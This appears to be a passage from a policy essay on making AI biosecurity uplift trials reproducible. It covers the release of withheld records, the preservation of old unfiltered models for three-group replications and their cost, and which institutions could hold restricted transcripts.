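Developers may also want to protect commercial secrets, such as an unreleased model or the instructions they gave it. If they release the scores and code but withhold the conversations, outsiders can check the statistics but not the scoring, where the most important mistakes may be.

Commercial secrets usually stop being sensitive sooner than dangerous information does, so a developer could agree to release most of the withheld records a year after the model's launch while keeping any weapons-related details restricted. The release would come too late to affect the launch, but it would let researchers judge how far to trust the developer's earlier claims.

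### When the original model is gone

The Active Site trial would be extremely difficult to repeat exactly. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, and they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. Anyone repeating the trial would need the same models, without safety filters, available on the same days.

Researchers could instead ask the same question with a current model. But if AI users did much better this time, researchers couldn't be sure whether the new model was more helpful or the first result was partly due to chance. A trial with three groups could separate these explanations by giving one group the internet, one the old model and one the new model. At Active Site's cost of about $12,000 per participant, a third group of 76 people would add roughly $900,000.

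That design works only if the developer has kept the old version. Storing a model is fairly simple, but the developer also has to maintain the software that runs it and protect any copy that lacks safety filters. It would be reasonable to ask developers to do this for a few years when they cite a model's trial as evidence of safety. Researchers can avoid relying on a developer by testing a model they can download and keep, although the result may not apply to a company's best private system.

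If the model is lost, the best substitute is a complete record of how people used it. Kelly and colleagues note that reproducibility for closed models depends on logs, prompts and metadata (details such as the date, model version and settings). Experts can use these records to assess the advice the old model gave, but they can't find out how it would have answered new questions.

### Who could hold restricted records

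University data centres have long protected personal records, but most are not equipped to store information about weapons. Government AI institutes are better equipped to handle dangerous material. However, an institute that depends on developers for early access to models may be reluctant to upset them by approving a hostile reanalysis. Specialist evaluators such as SecureBio have the right expertise but face the same conflict of interest.

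No organisation seems to have taken on this role for the whole field. Institutes and outside evaluators already see unpublished information when they test models before release, but that is different from keeping an archive that other researchers can apply to use.

With so few studies, the field could start small, with a university centre holding the personal records and a government institute holding the dangerous transcripts, under one application process. Both should publish a list of the studies they hold, every request for access, and the reason for any refusal. Outsiders could then see whether critics were getting access to the data.
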